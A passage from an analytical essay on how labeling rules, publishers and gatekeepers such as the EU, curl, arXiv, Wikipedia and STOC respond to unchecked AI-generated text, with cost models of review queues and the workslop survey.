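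These limits can be defended on the grounds that the Commission's stated aims include protecting democratic debate and public trust in information, and an internal memo threatens neither. People who receive a document privately can also ask the sender how they produced it, and a client can set its own terms. Those remedies depend on the recipient suspecting undisclosed AI use. The Australian employment department had agreed to one use of AI in Deloitte's review, but Deloitte did not tell it about a second.

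Consultants' reports that later become public are a difficult case. Deloitte wrote its review for a client, but the public could read it, and it concerned the treatment of people on welfare, a matter of public interest. If a European ministry published such a report today, the ministry would probably not be the deployer, because the guidelines exclude organizations that commission work without deciding how the contractor uses AI. The consultant would be the deployer but not the publisher. The guidelines' example of a consultant concerns advice that stays with the client, so it doesn't settle who, if anyone, would have to add a label.

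KPMG's report on customer experience is closer to what the rule targets, since KPMG published it itself and presented it as information about how businesses use AI. If KPMG had published it in the EU after August 2026 and a model had written parts of it, the report would probably have needed a label or a real review. KPMG could have argued that the report was advertising for its services, but a report with 45 references would be hard to present as a product description.

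Crime-fighting agencies have a separate exemption. Police can publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat on social media without a review or a label if the law authorizes them to use AI in this way to prevent or investigate crimes. A false warning could cause more harm than most texts that need a label.

### What the label protects

LessWrong requires a label on text that a model wrote, even if a person has edited it thoroughly. The EU drops its labeling requirement once someone has examined the substance and someone accepts responsibility for the text. The rules differ because they have different purposes. LessWrong's moderators want readers to be able to take statements such as "I was surprised by this" as evidence of what the author felt. The EU rule mainly protects the public from information that nobody has checked and nobody will answer for.

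The EU's own account of the label is less consistent. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote that the label is meant to tell people that a text is of artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. If only origin mattered, human review would make no difference, because a model would still have written the first draft. The European Commission's page introducing the rules, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, lists helping people "calibrate their trust" among the purposes, which fits the exception for reviewed text better.

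Readers cannot always tell from the presence or absence of a label whether a model wrote an article or whether anyone reviewed it. An article without a label may be a person's work or a model's work that an editor approved. A label suggests that nobody reviewed the article, but a cautious publisher may also label reviewed text to remove any risk of a fine. The icons that accompany the code distinguish text a model generated from text it modified, but none of them shows whether anyone checked the text.

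For a storm warning, it hardly matters who chose the words, because people need to know that the storm is coming and a meteorologist's check gives them good reason to believe it. It matters more for opinion pieces, and the European Commission counts communicating opinions as informing the public. If a politician has a model write a newspaper column about why they changed their mind on immigration, the editor can verify every statistic and publish it without a label, but readers will still not know whether the politician ever had the thoughts it describes.

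## The view that recipients may refuse or ration

Rules about signing, labeling and review apply to the sender. Editors, archive moderators and software maintainers who receive more text than they can read have begun to set their own conditions. Some refuse any text that clearly has not been checked. Others limit how much one person may submit, however carefully that person works.

### Why a recipient may owe nothing

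Sending someone a document is a request for their time. When an analyst signs a thirty-page AI-generated report without reviewing it, a manager who reads the whole report gives it more attention than the analyst did. On this view, the manager may send the report back unread, and the analyst has no grounds for complaint.

The manager loses little by refusing, since a manager who wants a chatbot's opinion of the competition can ask a chatbot for it. Rust's reviewers made the same point about their contributors' answers.

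The refusal also benefits other senders. Suppose a committee can read 100 papers properly and receives 100 sound ones. If 300 unchecked papers that look much the same arrive too, and the committee picks at random, it will read only about 25 of the sound ones. More readers and AI both help up to a point. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, conclude that AI speeds up writing, revising and even reviewing papers far more easily than it speeds up confirming the evidence and making a decision that somebody will answer for.

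Some overloaded recipients have compared their position to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that ordinary users cannot get through. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, has made this comparison, as have computer scientists who study the flood of AI-written survey articles. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg wrote that the project would charge people for wasting its time if it could.

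The argument is incomplete, however, because a text that its sender never read may still contain something true, and other people may need the recipient to act on it. This has happened on a large scale at curl.

### curl's security reports

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across networks. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices, so a flaw in it could affect almost anyone. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty, through a platform called HackerOne. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

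By then anyone could ask a chatbot to find a flaw and paste the answer into the form. About a fifth of that year's submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions were genuine. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so one report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. At a 5% success rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every real flaw. Some members of the seven-person team had about three hours a week to give.

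Stenberg first tried rules aimed at the senders. From May 2025 every reporter had to say whether they had used AI, and the project banned anyone who sent slop. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reporters admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day, which also let them ignore the reputation points that HackerOne deducted. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. He also considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it either.

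On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg described the end of payments as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Over the next month curl received only eight reports, one of them genuine, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026. GitHub lacked features that the team wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports and mark them as invalid, and *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

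The reports then became much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters had used AI. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been practically gone since the spring.

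Ending the rewards probably explains only part of this. It may well have kept away people who were guessing for money, although the change of platform could also account for some of the quiet month. But when Stenberg asked other projects in April whether their reports had changed too, people from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. Not all of those projects had stopped paying bounties that winter, so better models are a more likely explanation for the higher quality.

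Accurate reports did not reduce the curl team's workload. In mid-2025 the team was getting about two reports a week, which Stenberg estimated took between 3 and 24 hours in total. In May 2026 he reported more than one a day. If each took as long as before, the weekly total was between about 10 and 84 hours, more than three times as much, even though the time spent per genuine flaw had fallen to roughly a third. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

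curl's later measures ration the team's time without trying to identify careless senders. In July 2026 it accepted no vulnerability reports at all. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) told anyone who found an emergency to wait until August or buy a support contract, since paying customers kept their normal service. In October, when about ten reports a day were arriving, the project announced that from 26 October reporters must file all but the most serious flaws publicly on GitHub. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) admits that this does not shrink the work on each report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. He hopes that more people will share the burden.

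The curl team had also discussed dismissing every low-severity report but decided it could not, because the international catalog of known vulnerabilities has an appeals process and someone else would register any genuine flaw that curl refused to register.

Stenberg gives the best objection to a blanket right of refusal in his answer to people who tell him to ignore machine-made reports. If curl threw away accurate reports because of how they were produced, its users would remain exposed to the flaws. A maintainer may owe nothing to a stranger who pasted in a report without reading it, but he has obligations to the people who run his software, some of them contractual.

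He still thinks senders owe him a short first paragraph, written by a person, that says what the problem is. Reports now run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. Writing the paragraph would take a few minutes, but it would be hard for somebody who did not understand the report. Proposed code changes also come with long explanations, and in *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 he suspected that some contributors pasted these in because they did not understand what their AI agent had written. curl responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

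### arXiv and the survey articles

arXiv is a server where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission belongs there but do not referee it.

Survey articles, which summarize the research on a topic, are well suited to AI generation because they need no new results. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, counted 10,063 computer science papers posted to arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "review". The yearly number rose throughout, and the rise accelerated around 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its competitors appeared. The average score that an AI detector gave these papers followed the same pattern, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer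 than two collaborators.

Their complaint is mostly about waste. They found more than five reviews of the same new technical standard within about a month, and in a sample of ten recent surveys on one topic, pairs shared 60% to 70% of their references on average. They argue that once a topic has several surveys, another adds almost nothing to scholarship but gives everyone more to search through. Reviewers lose time verifying suspicious references, and newcomers cannot tell which survey to trust. They also worry that weak surveys will cite one another until they look authoritative.

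The evidence for the growth is better than the evidence for its cause. Computer science as a whole grew quickly in those years, and experts writing without AI would also cite many of the same famous papers. Lin and colleagues propose fairly mild remedies. They want authors to disclose how they used AI, experts to oversee the writing, and communities to keep shared surveys up to date.

arXiv went further. In *Attention Authors* (2025) it announced on 31 October 2025 that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its stated reason, as quoted by HKUST Library, was that AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". The change was narrower than many first thought, and 404 Media had to correct a story implying that arXiv had stopped taking all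 computer science papers still under review.

Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the reasoning because arXiv had published no figures to support it. Machine-written text was more common in review papers than in others. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and they included almost six times as many machine-written papers as the reviews did. A rule that covered every machine-written review would therefore reach about one in seven machine-written papers. The rule also affects some fields much more than others, and the section on computers and society could lose half of its papers.

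### A year's suspension for unchecked text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a standard one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote. After the ban, they would have to get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv, 404 Media reported. His examples of such evidence were invented references and remarks the model had addressed to its user, such as an offer to change a summary or a reminder to replace the numbers in a table with real ones.

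Unlike the survey rule, this one targets the failure to check. It does not penalize careful authors who draft with AI, and moderators need not prove how much of the text a model wrote. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, explained the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). Software and readers' complaints identify suspect papers. arXiv holds all co-authors responsible unless somebody added them without their consent, which it treats as serious misconduct. It leaves very large collaborations to find and discipline the member who posted the paper. A suspended author can ask to return. Depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv may then require the author's papers to be peer reviewed first, a condition that typically ends after three papers.

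Dietterich's justification is that a reader can't trust anything in a paper whose authors left such evidence in it. As a statement of fact, that goes too far, because a physicist could run a sound experiment and let a chatbot ruin the bibliography, much as Deloitte said had happened with its Australian report. It is more reasonable as a rule for volunteers who don't have time to find out which parts are sound.

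Critics welcomed the ban but called it unenforceable, Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. One told Nature that banned researchers would continue elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host irresponsible work, and that platforms need to act together.

arXiv is more worried about authors who comply with the rule but evade its purpose. Deleting a chatbot's remarks and searching for each title takes much less time than reading the sources, but an author who does only this will still pass on misdescribed studies. The penalty therefore encourages authors to do the quickest kind of checking, though that would be better than none. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools for spotting bad papers don't stay useful for long, because models improve and users react to whatever arXiv does.

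### The monthly limit

At the start of October 2026, arXiv began to limit everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, in every subject. Rejected papers count toward the limit. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, gives the figures behind it. In September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions to its AI section had grown more than sixfold. Gault (2026) reported that moderators were struggling to keep up.

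According to Avasthi, arXiv reasons that human writing speed used to limit how much most people could produce, and moderators had to deal only with the rare person who wrote far more. AI has removed that limit, so arXiv has set its own to match the moderators' available time.

The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is a short trial, and the number might have been higher without the limit. But most researchers do not write two papers a month, so the limit does not affect them, and a large group can spread its papers among its members. If growth comes mainly from many people each submitting slightly more, a limit on the most prolific will do little to slow it.

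### Wikipedia's deletion rule

English Wikipedia, like arXiv, relies on volunteers. Since August 2025 its deletion policy has let an administrator remove an unreviewed AI page without the usual week of discussion among editors. The rule applies only if the page contains traces that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as remarks that the model addressed to its user, or references that do not exist or make no sense.

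The rule addresses the imbalance in effort, since a week's debate among several editors is a poor use of time if one person generated the page in a minute. It is also cautious, because a fluent page whose sources exist must go through the ordinary process even if everyone suspects a chatbot wrote it. This protects editors from false accusations, but it leaves the harder errors to the people who open the sources.

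### Conferences

Large machine-learning conferences have disagreed about whether to judge invented references as misconduct or by their effect on a paper's results. The program chairs of ICLR announced in November 2025 that they were rejecting papers with invented references without further review, and that they considered such references a breach of the conference's code of ethics. NeurIPS was more lenient with papers it had already accepted for 2025. After GPTZero reported more than 100 invented references in about fifty of them, the organizers responded that a bad reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

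The 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, focus on whether authors understand their papers. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A proof can be correct even if the person who submits it cannot explain why, and checking the references would not reveal that lack of understanding. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

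In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions. The two previous editions had drawn about 800. The rules have not brought submissions down, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Few theorists would ever have reached the limit of five.

The video is a more interesting measure because it takes the author some effort and gives the reviewer something to judge before reading a long proof. An author could still read aloud a script written by a model. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but 1,665 half-hour interviews would take more than 800 hours. Making names public gives authors a reason to hold back a paper they cannot defend, since colleagues may ask about it even if the committee rejects it. How well either measure works will be clearer once the committee has reviewed the papers.

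### Which measures single out unchecked work

| Measure | What it acts on | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's suspension, Wikipedia's deletion rule, ICLR's rejections | Unchecked work that leaves obvious traces | Careless authors and their co-authors |
| STOC's video | Work that its author cannot explain | Authors who speak poorly on camera |
| curl's end to rewards | Reports sent in the hope of money | Researchers who earned the rewards |
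| arXiv's rule on review articles | One kind of paper, checked or not | Careful authors of reviews |
| arXiv's endorsement rule | Authors without a record in the field | Newcomers without contacts |
| Limits at arXiv, STOC and curl, and curl's closed month | Volume only | Prolific contributors, and anyone with an urgent report in July |

Only the measures in the first two rows depend on how the author treated the text. They require a moderator to look at each submission, or at least each one that software flags, so they take up the time that the other measures are meant to save. Limits take little of that time because a computer can do the counting.

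Refusing all machine-written text requires a definition of it. In July 2026 developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, discussed a list of seven categories, ranging from text that a person had typed entirely to text that a person had only selected, understood and taken responsibility for. Tom (2026) objected that all but the first seemed to include large passages written by a model. A gatekeeper who instead refuses invented references does not need to define machine-written text.

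### Newcomers, honest authors and second-language writers

Filters based on reputation are hardest on people who have none. Until January 2026 an email address from a reputable institution was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since 21 January a first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Authors with earlier papers in the same section are exempt. A doctoral student in a large department can get an endorsement from a supervisor, but an independent researcher has to ask strangers, who have less reason than before to vouch for someone they don't know. Ralph Wijers, an astrophysicist who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said that the rule is meant to curb a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

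Limits on the number of submissions restrict beginners less than they first appear to, because a beginner with one paper or one code change is well below them. At curl, the limit of two open changes did not keep new people out. *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026 reports that more people, and more first-timers, will have had code accepted in 2026 than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks AI is giving many of them the help and confidence they need. He welcomes this, although he spends more time reviewing. arXiv's limit is stricter, because a newcomer who misjudges what the moderators accept and has two papers rejected must wait until the next month to submit again.

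Rules that exclude a whole type of document also exclude honest work. A scholar who spends a year on a review of privacy law for arXiv's computers and society section must now wait for a journal to accept it, which can take many months, though preprint servers exist to avoid that wait. In July 2026, a researcher who had found and confirmed a serious flaw in curl could not report it to the project without a paid contract. Stenberg defended the policy by saying that the maintainers needed a break. The risk was probably small, since no flaw in curl had been rated "high" severity since October 2023, but few other projects could make that argument with the same confidence.

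In November 2025 arXiv announced that papers in languages other than English must come with a full English version. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, which arXiv's administrators called a record. Wijers said that the decision was not entirely comfortable, but that moderators cannot judge papers they cannot read and that papers in English reach more people. Many authors will presumably use a language model for the translation, and those who most need it are the least able to check the result. If the model leaves a remark in the English text, the author may miss it and face the suspension. STOC's video could also disadvantage people who work in a second language, although a halting explanation by someone who understands the proof may persuade a reviewer more than polished prose does.

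Avasthi objects to arXiv's limit on broader grounds. A researcher with AI tools and automated laboratory equipment can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. The limit ties the pace of publication to volunteers' hours rather than to the amount of good research. Avasthi disclosed that Claude had organized the post from a list of grievances and that the draft had then gone through argument and revision. The post is a fair example of work that the limit treats the same as unread output.

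arXiv's moderators could answer that they have no quick way to tell one from the other. Stenberg's experience supports them, since even reports that are accurate and useful can overwhelm the people who must act on them. But it also gives some support to Avasthi. When curl opened its minor reports to the public in October, it brought in more people to do the work. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 credits the larger number of public issues with giving newcomers more places to start.

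## The view that readers should judge the content, whoever wrote it

Avasthi complained that arXiv's monthly limit treats a careful author's third paper the same as text that nobody has read. People who would judge only the content share that complaint and extend it to the other rules. They see a signature, a label or a limit as a substitute for looking at the work. They argue that readers should ask whether a text is true and useful, regardless of who or what wrote it.

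### Why the author might not matter

curl's security reports are good evidence for this view. By the spring of 2026 nearly all of them came from people using AI, so maintainers who refused machine-written reports would have missed most of the real flaws.

Something similar may be happening in research. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 human-run laboratories used 936 AI agents to produce 936 studies, with code and data, over twelve weeks. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigor and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance. On average, a reader would have been wrong to distrust the agents' measurements because of their origin, but right to expect less from their ideas.

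Others defend the view on principle. Kodsi, whom Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* quotes and disputes, argues that people write to communicate, and that writers have always relied on teachers, editors and style guides. Abi Awomosu, in an essay summarized in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026), cares less about whether someone used AI than about whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the analysis. This test is strict enough that the analyst who had a chatbot write the report on competitors would fail it.

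Another practical argument is that if almost everyone drafts with AI, almost every honest author will need a label, and labels will no longer help readers choose. Readers also have little evidence for working out who or what wrote an unlabeled text. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 people to decide who or what had written a set of texts, and concluded that the participants' assumptions came from "felt sense".

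### A short brief and a machine-checked appendix

Kostakos describes how peer review might work if reviewers mostly ignored the writing. Each submission would have a 1,500-word brief that presents the idea and argues for its value, and an appendix of unlimited length for the procedures, results, data, related work and references.

People would review only the brief, judging whether the research is worth doing, whether the method persuades them, and whether the probable benefits justify the work. Models would check the appendix by recomputing the statistics, rerunning the code and querying the data again, and would give the reviewer a checklist of the results. A paper would have to pass both the human review and the models' checks.

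Kostakos would have reviewers assess the idea directly. He argues that prose no longer shows how an author thinks, because a model can write it whatever the author did or understood. This is his answer to the obvious objection that reviewers who ignore the writing lose their best evidence of the author's thinking. When the prose itself is the contribution, as in an essay, the appendix would contain the whole text as its author wrote it, and the brief would cover what the text argues and why that matters.

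This deals with what readers can infer from prose, but writing may also make the author think. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), which names Claude as co-author, sums up the worry as vague ideas going in and polished paragraphs coming out. A model can turn vague ideas into a polished 1,500-word brief as easily as into a long paper. STOC's committee asks authors for a video to check whether they understand their own proofs. Kostakos does not ask for such evidence, so a sound result would pass even if its author could not explain it.

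He thinks a more serious objection is that people would be grading a sales pitch while nobody looked at the methods. He replies that rerunning an analysis is a much stronger check than having a tired reviewer skim the methods section. Bichler and Gopal report a result that supports him. In a journal founded by the AI agents, referees working only from the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected ones, so reading alone hardly separated the two. Rerunning the code has a different weakness, since code that analyzes invented data will reproduce the invented result every time.

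Kostakos admits that reviewers could still paste the brief into a chatbot, but hopes that a short list of questions will make this less tempting. If many still do, the reviews could be poor. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of ICLR papers and found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. Having a model rewrite a paper could also significantly raise the scores they gave it, so they were rewarding the polish that Kostakos wants reviewers to ignore.

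Human reviewers seem to reward good presentation too. Bichler and Gopal analyzed 150,634 ICLR reviews. Among reviewers who gave the same paper equal scores for soundness and contribution, those who scored its presentation one point higher gave it an overall rating about 0.2 standard deviations higher on average in 2024 and 2025. That is roughly 40% of the difference associated with an extra point for contribution. Some of it may be fair credit for clarity, which helps a reviewer judge the evidence.

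Their theory partly supports Kostakos. When reviewers reward polish, authors put effort into it. As polish becomes easier to produce, it can draw more effort away from the research, so a journal gains more by committing to ignore it. But ignoring polish also loses some information, because capable authors tend to do both research and presentation well. If worthless papers become common and better polished than genuine ones, reviewers do better to count polish against a paper than to ignore it.

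### When better screening still means slower review

Reviewers might end up slower than before even if software does the technical checks. In Bichler and Gopal's model, a journal receives genuine contributions, flawed papers and marginal papers, which are correct but unimportant. AI takes over routine checks, so reviewers can handle more papers in the same hours, and it rejects some of the flawed papers before a person sees them. But AI also makes papers easier to produce, so more of them arrive, and checking for errors doesn't filter out the marginal ones.

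The model treats review as a queue:

average months in review = 1 ÷ (papers reviewers can handle per month − papers that reach them per month)

The wait for review grows quickly as spare capacity runs out. Review speeds up only if the capacity AI adds, plus the papers it rejects, exceeds the additional papers that reach reviewers.

In an example with invented numbers, reviewers have 120 hours a month and spend six on each paper, so they can handle 20 papers. Every month they receive 12 genuine papers, four flawed ones and two marginal ones. AI then cuts the time per paper to five hours, raising capacity to 24, and rejects half of the flawed papers.

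| Situation (illustrative) | Capacity per month | Papers reaching reviewers | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 18 | 15 days |
| AI checks, same submissions | 24 | 16 | 4 days |
| AI checks, 4 more marginal papers | 24 | 20 | 8 days |
| AI checks, 7 more marginal papers | 24 | 23 | 30 days |

AI has made room for six more papers, four through faster checks and two through rejections. A seventh makes the wait longer than before AI, even though each review is faster.

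In the last row, total submissions have risen by 39%, from 18 to 25. Bichler and Gopal report larger increases at two real venues. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and ICLR's rose from 7,404 in 2024 to 19,814 in 2026. Bichler and Gopal also cite evidence that much of the recent surge consists of papers that editors reject for lack of contribution rather than for errors. Nobody has measured how much capacity AI has added at these venues, so the numbers don't show which side of the line the venues are on.

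Kostakos's brief would shorten the queue more than better screening would, because it cuts the time that people spend on every paper, including the marginal ones. If reviewers could judge a brief and its checklist in one hour, the same 120 hours would cover 120 papers, and the wait would not return to 15 days until 118 papers reached them each month. If submissions grew as fast as ICLR's have since 2024, that would take about four years. It could happen sooner, because a 1,500-word brief also takes less work to write.

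### Proofs, code and ordinary reports

Formal mathematical proofs are the clearest case in which the author does not matter. They are written in a precise computer language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the check succeeds, the theorem holds whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, and no person needs to read the steps. Somebody still needs to read the statement of the theorem, because a valid proof can prove something other than what its author claims.

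Bichler and Gopal's own paper shows the limits of such a check. They used Lean to verify selected algebraic steps, including the accounting that connects spare capacity to delay. A reader can therefore rely on that algebra without redoing it, but Lean cannot check whether a real journal behaves like the queue in the model.

Anyone can run a program and its tests, but passing tests show only that the tested cases work. Karpiniec (2026), a paid programmer for about 18 years, writes in *PR review when everyone has LLMs* that he trusts AI code more than his own for much of his work. He still expects the person proposing a change to have read and understood the key parts, and he limits his advice to software where mistakes do little damage.

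Only a small part of the analyst's report on competitors could be checked this way. Software can add up the market shares, test whether the sixty links work, and search for the trade association's survey. A failed search would have been a good reason to look harder at footnote 14. But a reader who knows the market has to judge whether a real survey covered the right customers. When the report ranks one competitor as the greater threat, there is nothing yet to compare the ranking with. Most memos consist largely of claims like that, with fewer references and no data attached.

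### Shorter text, prompts and the reader's own AI

Several writers propose smaller changes that would save readers time without new systems. In *Generating words?*, the programmer Brandur Leach asks people who generate text to keep it short. He objects when 30 seconds of prompting produces ten minutes of reading, but he sees no problem if someone spends 15 seconds prompting and he spends 15 seconds skimming. He suggests asking the model for three to five paragraphs and a code example, and adds that the prompt alone might have been enough.

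This proposal is the easiest to follow and would remove most of the padding. It does less for accuracy, because the time needed to check a document depends on its claims, not its length. If the analyst had asked for one page, the manager would have read it in two minutes, but it could well have included the invented survey figure, perhaps without a footnote.

Others also support sending the prompt. Panickssery, in *Just Posting Some Prompts*, quotes the writer Byrne Hobart: "If you must publish AI-generated content, please just share the prompt." Hobart wants the prompt so that his own chatbot can write the essay with his interests in mind. Panickssery had never seen anyone do this, so he posted a set of his own prompts for research reports. For most of them, he could recover only a specification that Claude had written from his prompt. The LessWrong copy, *just posting some prompts*, carries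 an automated rejection notice for AI-written text.

Panickssery's examples show when the practice works. In one specification, he argues that industrialization reduced inequality and names the measures he thinks people should use instead of wealth, so a reader gets most of the argument from that paragraph. In another, he asks how criminal procedure varies among eleven countries and lists the topics to cover. That prompt contains no information about any country's law, so a reader who wants the answer still needs the report, and needs somebody to have checked it. The analyst's prompt would have been of the second kind, but sending it would at least have shown the manager how little the analyst had added.

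Prompts can be longer than the result. *Prompt around and find out* describes how Snyder wrote more than 3,000 words of prompts for an 18-slide presentation and kept three of the slides. Snyder had a better experience as a recipient, when a friend, Sam Schillace, sent a text file of his main ideas. Snyder had AI expand it into a six-page document and a two-paragraph summary, and trusted both because the two of them had already discussed the ideas several times. A stranger reading the six pages could not have told Schillace's ideas from the model's additions. If everyone in a group expands the file separately, they also have no common text to discuss.

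Karpiniec would let the recipient's AI do still more. He thinks a programmer who proposes a change should write a clear summary, and that reviewers should put their other questions to their own models, because asking the author wastes the author's time. When a reviewer's model finds a bug, he also sees no point in the reviewer politely rewriting the finding in their own words if the author will just paste it into another model to fix. He now often makes the fix himself.

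Not every sender provides a good summary, though. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Kenton Varda, who in July barred his team from having AI write descriptions of code changes. The descriptions repeated details Varda could see in the code and left out the "higher-level framing" he needed to review it.

Karpiniec's method suits code because the reviewer's model can examine the code itself. The manager's model can read the analyst's report, but it can't directly examine the competitors and their customers. It may search the web well, but it may also share the errors of the model that wrote the report. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

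Kuhle also works out how shared errors affect AI summaries of a whole field. Suppose that careful papers on a question are each right 80% of the time, independently, and that the other papers all copy one AI's wrong answer. A summary that reports the majority view will be right as long as the copied papers make up less than 37.5% of the total. Above that share, it repeats the AI's mistake to everyone who asks. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold falls to about 17%.

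### What readers do when they cannot check

In *midtermist12's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, midtermist12 argued that someone who finds a text compelling on its merits should examine it about as closely whether or not it shows signs of AI use. Another user called extra scrutiny of AI text "entirely rational". Part of the dispute was about a comparison with an author who has a history of fraud. midtermist12 answered that doubting such an author is prejudice, "albeit perhaps appropriately so".

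That concession weakens the argument considerably. The author's history is irrelevant only to a reader who can check every claim. Other readers have to guess how likely the text is to be right, and its origin is part of the evidence. Kuhle's model shows the consequences when writing takes less effort but checking does not.

A reader in the model can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Suppose the reader gains 1 from using a correct result and loses 2 from using an incorrect one. If checking a paper takes attention worth 0.2, the reader ignores authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trusts those who are right at least 90% of the time, and checks everyone in between. As more papers compete for the reader's attention, its value rises. When checking takes attention worth 0.5, the reader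 checks only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. At two thirds, the reader stops checking, trusts every author who is right more than two thirds of the time, and ignores the rest.

Text that is easy to produce therefore pushes readers to judge by the author's name instead of the content. Readers already tend to do this. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel Prize-winning co-author, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it named only a junior co-author. Leach, who asks others to keep generated text short, says he now starts skimming a long post after two paragraphs unless he already trusts its author not to use AI.

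In the same model, the trend reverses if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Readers then check more papers, including those by unknown authors. This has happened for formal proofs, where a program does the checking, and Kostakos hopes it will happen for statistics and code. It is much less likely for a report on competitors, where checking means telephoning customers or reading a survey's methods.

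Somebody has to check such a report, and telling the recipient to judge the content leaves that work to the recipient. The manager can spend five hours on the footnotes, ignore the report, or rely on the analyst because earlier reports turned out well. Relying on the analyst is easiest, but it makes sense only if the analyst checked this report as carefully as the earlier ones.

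## What unchecked text costs the colleagues who receive it

When a sender doesn't check a document, its recipients lose some of the time the sender saved. The best-known attempt to measure this loss is by BetterUp, which sells coaching and training to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online about "workslop", their word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to advance the task. They gave respondents the definition without the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). That was sensible, because an insulting term might have prompted people to complain.

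About 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each instance. The researchers used these answers and respondents' average salary to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

Nobody inspected the documents. Respondents judged for themselves that a piece of work was AI-generated and poor, and they estimated the time from memory.

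### The arithmetic behind $9 million

The calculation has four inputs:

10,000 workers × 40% affected × $186 a month × 12 months = $8.9 million

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* rounds this to $9 million. Built In's *What Is Workslop?* uses 41% as the share of workers affected, which gives $9.15 million and would explain why most reports give the total as "more than" $9 million. Fortune (2025) described the $186 as a monthly cost per employee, without limiting it to the workers affected. That would come to $22.3 million for the same company, but Fortune still gave the total as $9 million.

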